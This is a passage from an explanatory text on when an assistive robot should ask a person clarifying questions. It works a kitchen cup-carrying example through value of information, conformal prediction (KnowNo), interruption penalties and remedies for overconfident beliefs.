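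The red plastic question still gains the most bits of information of the four questions, and the robot could ask it in words or with a picture. But if she says yes, there is a 60% chance that blue glass needs care, and if she says no, there is an 80% chance. The robot carries blue glass low in both cases, so her answer would not change anything it does in this house.

After an answer about blue glass, the robot knows what to do and the expected cost falls from 0.3 to zero. If the question itself costs 2, it pays for itself after seven trips with a blue glass cup. The saving from an answer is called its value of information:

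value of information = expected cost of acting now − expected cost of acting after the answer

| Question | Bits gained | Saved per blue glass trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red plastic | 1 | 0 |
| Blue glass | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| "Why?", with an ideal answer | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Blue glass, one answer in ten wrong | 0.46 | 0 |

In the last row, one question saves nothing because neither answer would change what the robot does. With these costs, the robot should carry a blue glass cup high only if the chance that she wants it low is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If one answer in ten is wrong, a "no" lowers that chance from 70% to 21%, so the robot still carries the cup low. A second "no" would lower it to 3%, provided the errors are independent, and the robot would then carry the cup high. Two questions together save 0.17 per trip, so a robot that considers only one question at a time would stop too early.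 The proof about stopping applies when the value of questions is measured in bits, because that value doesn't increase in combination like this.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the calculation to AI agents that talk to people. At each turn, the agent calculates the expected benefit of each candidate question and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the best question if the result is positive and otherwise acts. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information. If so, a robot that decides this way should also seem reasonable to the person it interrupts.

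Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, consider usefulness when choosing comparison questions. The designer first specifies how to measure whether two rewards agree, for instance by whether they rank the same motions in the same order. The robot then picks the question whose answer should leave the plausible rewards in closest agreement. In the house without plastic, two rules drawn at random from the robot's beliefs disagree about blue glass 42% of the time. An answer about red plastic would reduce that to 40% on average, and one about blue glass to zero.

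The designer measures agreement on the situations where the robot will work, which can differ from those the robot asks about. In one test, the robot asked questions about a simulated feeding task with one make of arm, and the researchers scored the learned reward on another make. Their method learned better rewards than information gain did, and across all their experiments the improvement reached 85%. Simulated people gave all the answers, about 95% of them correctly, so the experiments don't show whether real people find these questions easy.

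### Asking when more than one option survives

All these calculations assume that the robot's probabilities are accurate. We have no particular reason to trust them if they come from a language model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to work out how far a language model's confidence can be trusted. The robot can then decide when to ask about an ambiguous instruction, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

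1. The language model lists possible next actions, to which the system adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a score between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 example situations with the right answer for each, and record the score that the model gave to the right answer.
3. They set a threshold that most of these right answers reach. For a success rate of 85%, that is the score reached by 341 of the 400 (401 × 0.85, rounded up). They then adjust it slightly, to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.
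4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one survives, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

This applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets of answers with a known error rate. Suppose the robot gives "carry the blue glass cup low" a score of 0.7 and "carry it high" a score of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, both answers stay in the set, so the robot asks. Raising the threshold to 0.35 removes "carry it high," so the robot carries the cup low without asking.

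A real arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, and would have succeeded in 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72%. In an office kitchen, KnowNo asked in 67% of trials and the simpler method in 81%. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee doesn't cover the arm's failures. With a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its target for correct plans but asked in 86% of trials.

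The guarantee holds on average over situations like the 400 examples. Suppose 360 of them involve red glass cups and 40 involve blue ones. The model has learned "red" instead of "glass", so it gives the right answer a score of 0.99 for every red glass cup and 0.01 for every blue one. With a target of 85%, the threshold is 0.99, so only one option survives each time and the robot never asks. It is right on 90% of trips, which meets the target even though it carries every blue glass cup high. If the woman then buys enough blue glass cups that half of all trips involve one, the robot is right only half the time. The procedure doesn't detect the change, because the guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mixture as the examples.

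A stricter target doesn't help much here. A 95% target would lower the threshold to 0.01, so both options would pass it on every trip and the robot would ask about every cup in the house. The confidence scores for blue glass are exactly the same as those for red glass, so the robot can't ask about one without asking about the other. The error rate also counts a broken glass and a needless detour as one error each.

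Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's home, while the user tells it what she really wants. That would deal with the differences between households, but the user would have to label hundreds of cases before the robot knew when to ask, and do it again when the household changed. The researchers took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases. They also assumed that the person always answers correctly, but people who are tired of questions may not.

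### Now, or when the blue cup turns up

While the robot is carrying only red glass cups, all four rules lead to the same action, so it can wait to ask until a blue glass cup appears. She can then look at the cup, and the robot can use her answer immediately. If there is a 50% chance that no blue glass cup ever appears, waiting also halves the expected penalty for asking, from 2 to 1.

If the robot waits to ask, she may be out when the cup appears, or may have forgotten why she pushed. That risk is small in this kitchen because the robot can carry the cup low in the meantime, at an expected loss of 0.3 per trip. If both mistakes led to large losses and the robot had no cautious option, it should ask right after the push.

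The robot could also carry the blue glass cup high while she is watching and let her correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* finds that asking isn't always efficient when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose the effort of a correction counts as a loss of 1, and she never misses an unwanted trip. There is a 70% chance that she wants the cup low, so the average loss from trying is 0.7, compared with 2 from asking. If she misses one unwanted trip in five, and each miss counts as a loss of 10, the average rises to 0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.96, nearly as much as asking. The robot also learns less from her silence, since she may have missed the trip.

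A busy person may not be able to answer at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents whose tasks all compete for one person's attention. An agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, and anything it learns by itself frees the person to help with something else. The kitchen robot could put the red glass cups away first and leave the blue one on the counter. Meanwhile, it might learn from seeing her carry the blue one herself.

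Questions also become more annoying when they come close together. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) therefore uses a penalty for interrupting that is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, exceeds the current penalty. This spaces the questions out, but because the rule weighs the penalty against uncertainty, the robot could still interrupt her in the house without plastic to settle something that affects no decision.

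*PACT* (2026) proposes a single score for how well a robot balances help against questions:

utility = share of steps on which the robot helped correctly / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that never asks and is right on 80% of steps scores 0.8. A robot that is always right but asks at every fourth step gets the same score, since 1/1.25 = 0.8. A robot that asks at every step can score at most 0.5. The score is useful for comparing robots on the same task, but like KnowNo's error rate, it treats all mistakes as equally bad. It also gives a yes-or-no question the same weight as a "why?" question.

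By this standard, the published robots ask often. In the food-sorting test, KnowNo needed help at least once in 92% of trials. Cakmak and Thomaz found that asking and answering a question took about 17 seconds with their robot Simon. At that rate, twenty questions a day would take nearly six minutes. People might tolerate that in the first week but not by the tenth, and a laboratory session of 30 questions can't show whether their tolerance would last.

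### Confident and wrong

Suppose the robot assigns 99.7% probability to "red" and 0.1% to each of the other three rules, when she meant glass. It then assigns a 0.2% probability to a blue glass cup needing care. The expected penalty for carrying the cup high is 0.02, so the robot calculates that it would take 100 trips to offset a penalty of 2 for asking a question. Each of those trips actually incurs a penalty of 10. The expected information gain is also only about 0.02 bits. The main weakness of every method so far is that it relies on the robot's beliefs to decide whether those beliefs need checking.

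A robot can get into this state by treating cups it happened to be holding as carefully chosen examples, taking her absence for approval, or learning colour from images because colour is easier to detect. Letting it think for longer may not help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased and failed to adapt their questions to the situation.

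*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares the expected loss when a robot acts on its own diagnosis of a failure with the expected loss when it asks a person first. If its diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting has an expected loss of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. At 80%, acting has an expected loss of 3.0 and asking 4.8, so it should act. An overconfident robot that is right 40% of the time but believes the figure is 80% will act, and on average lose 1.6 more than if it had asked. The paper notes that the decision depends on the robot's own accuracy, not on what a better robot might achieve. A robot can estimate its accuracy by comparing its predictions with what the person later said, but if it asks only when it is unsure, it collects no such record for the cases where it is sure.

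One remedy is to stop the robot from ruling out rival rules that it hasn't tested. Suppose every rule that fits all her pushes keeps a probability of at least 5%. "Red" then has 85%, and the blue glass cup has a 10% chance of needing care. That is just above the 9% limit, so the robot carries the cup low. The expected penalty for needless care is 0.9 per trip, and a question about blue glass now breaks even after three trips instead of 100. Once she has answered, the robot can remove the minimum for the rules that her answer contradicts. This works only with a small number of rivals, because twenty rules at 5% each would use up all the probability.

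Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter already contains something similar. Before each correction, it can add a little variance to every weight, because people may not know exactly what they want and their preferences may shift. This keeps the robot from ever becoming completely certain. But the extra variance doesn't depend on whether anybody has tested a weight, so if the robot used it to choose questions, it would eventually ask the person again about things she had already settled.

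With neural networks, the usual way to keep track of rival explanations is to train several networks and look for disagreement. Mehta and Losey train a group of reward networks on a person's demonstrations, corrections and rankings, and their robot can then ask the person to rank motions chosen to reduce its uncertainty. This works only if the networks have learned different things. Scimeca and colleagues' networks nearly all learned to rely on colour, whatever their random starting point. A group trained on red glass cups could therefore all learn "red" and agree about the blue glass cup, which would give the robot no reason to ask. The networks that Zhou and Biyik sample around a single trained one might have the same problem.

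Making the networks differ on purpose would be safer. An engineer could train one on pictures without colour and another on colour pictures with the signs of glass blurred out. If both networks fit all of the user's corrections, the data haven't separated colour from glass, however confident each network is. The networks will also disagree about a blue glass cup, which gives the robot a reason to ask about it.

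The robot could also use a fixed rule that ignores its confidence. It keeps a list of the properties shared by every object she has corrected in the same way. When it first meets an object that has some of those properties but not others, it asks about that object, or takes the cautious option if she isn't there. If all her pushes have involved red glass cups, the robot would ask about the next blue glass cup and the next red plastic one. Each question carries a penalty of 2, so the two together total less than half the penalty for carrying one blue glass cup high against her wish.

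This seems the best of the remedies for a household robot, because it needs no accurate probabilities and asks only when there is a real object to ask about. But the number of questions can grow with the list. If ten properties have never varied, the robot may have ten questions, and it should start with those where a mistake would break something. A language model could help by removing properties that hardly ever matter, but that would bring back the problem of the cup from her daughter.

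The fixed rule also can't cover a property that nobody listed, such as how full the cup is. To catch errors involving such a property, the robot could occasionally pick a trip at random and ask about it even though it is confident of the answer. Random checks are slow to find rare errors. If one trip in ten involves a blue glass cup and the robot checks one trip in twenty, it will take 200 trips on average to check a blue glass cup. But random checks also measure how often the robot is right when it is confident, and eventually one will fall on a full plastic cup that the robot was about to carry high.
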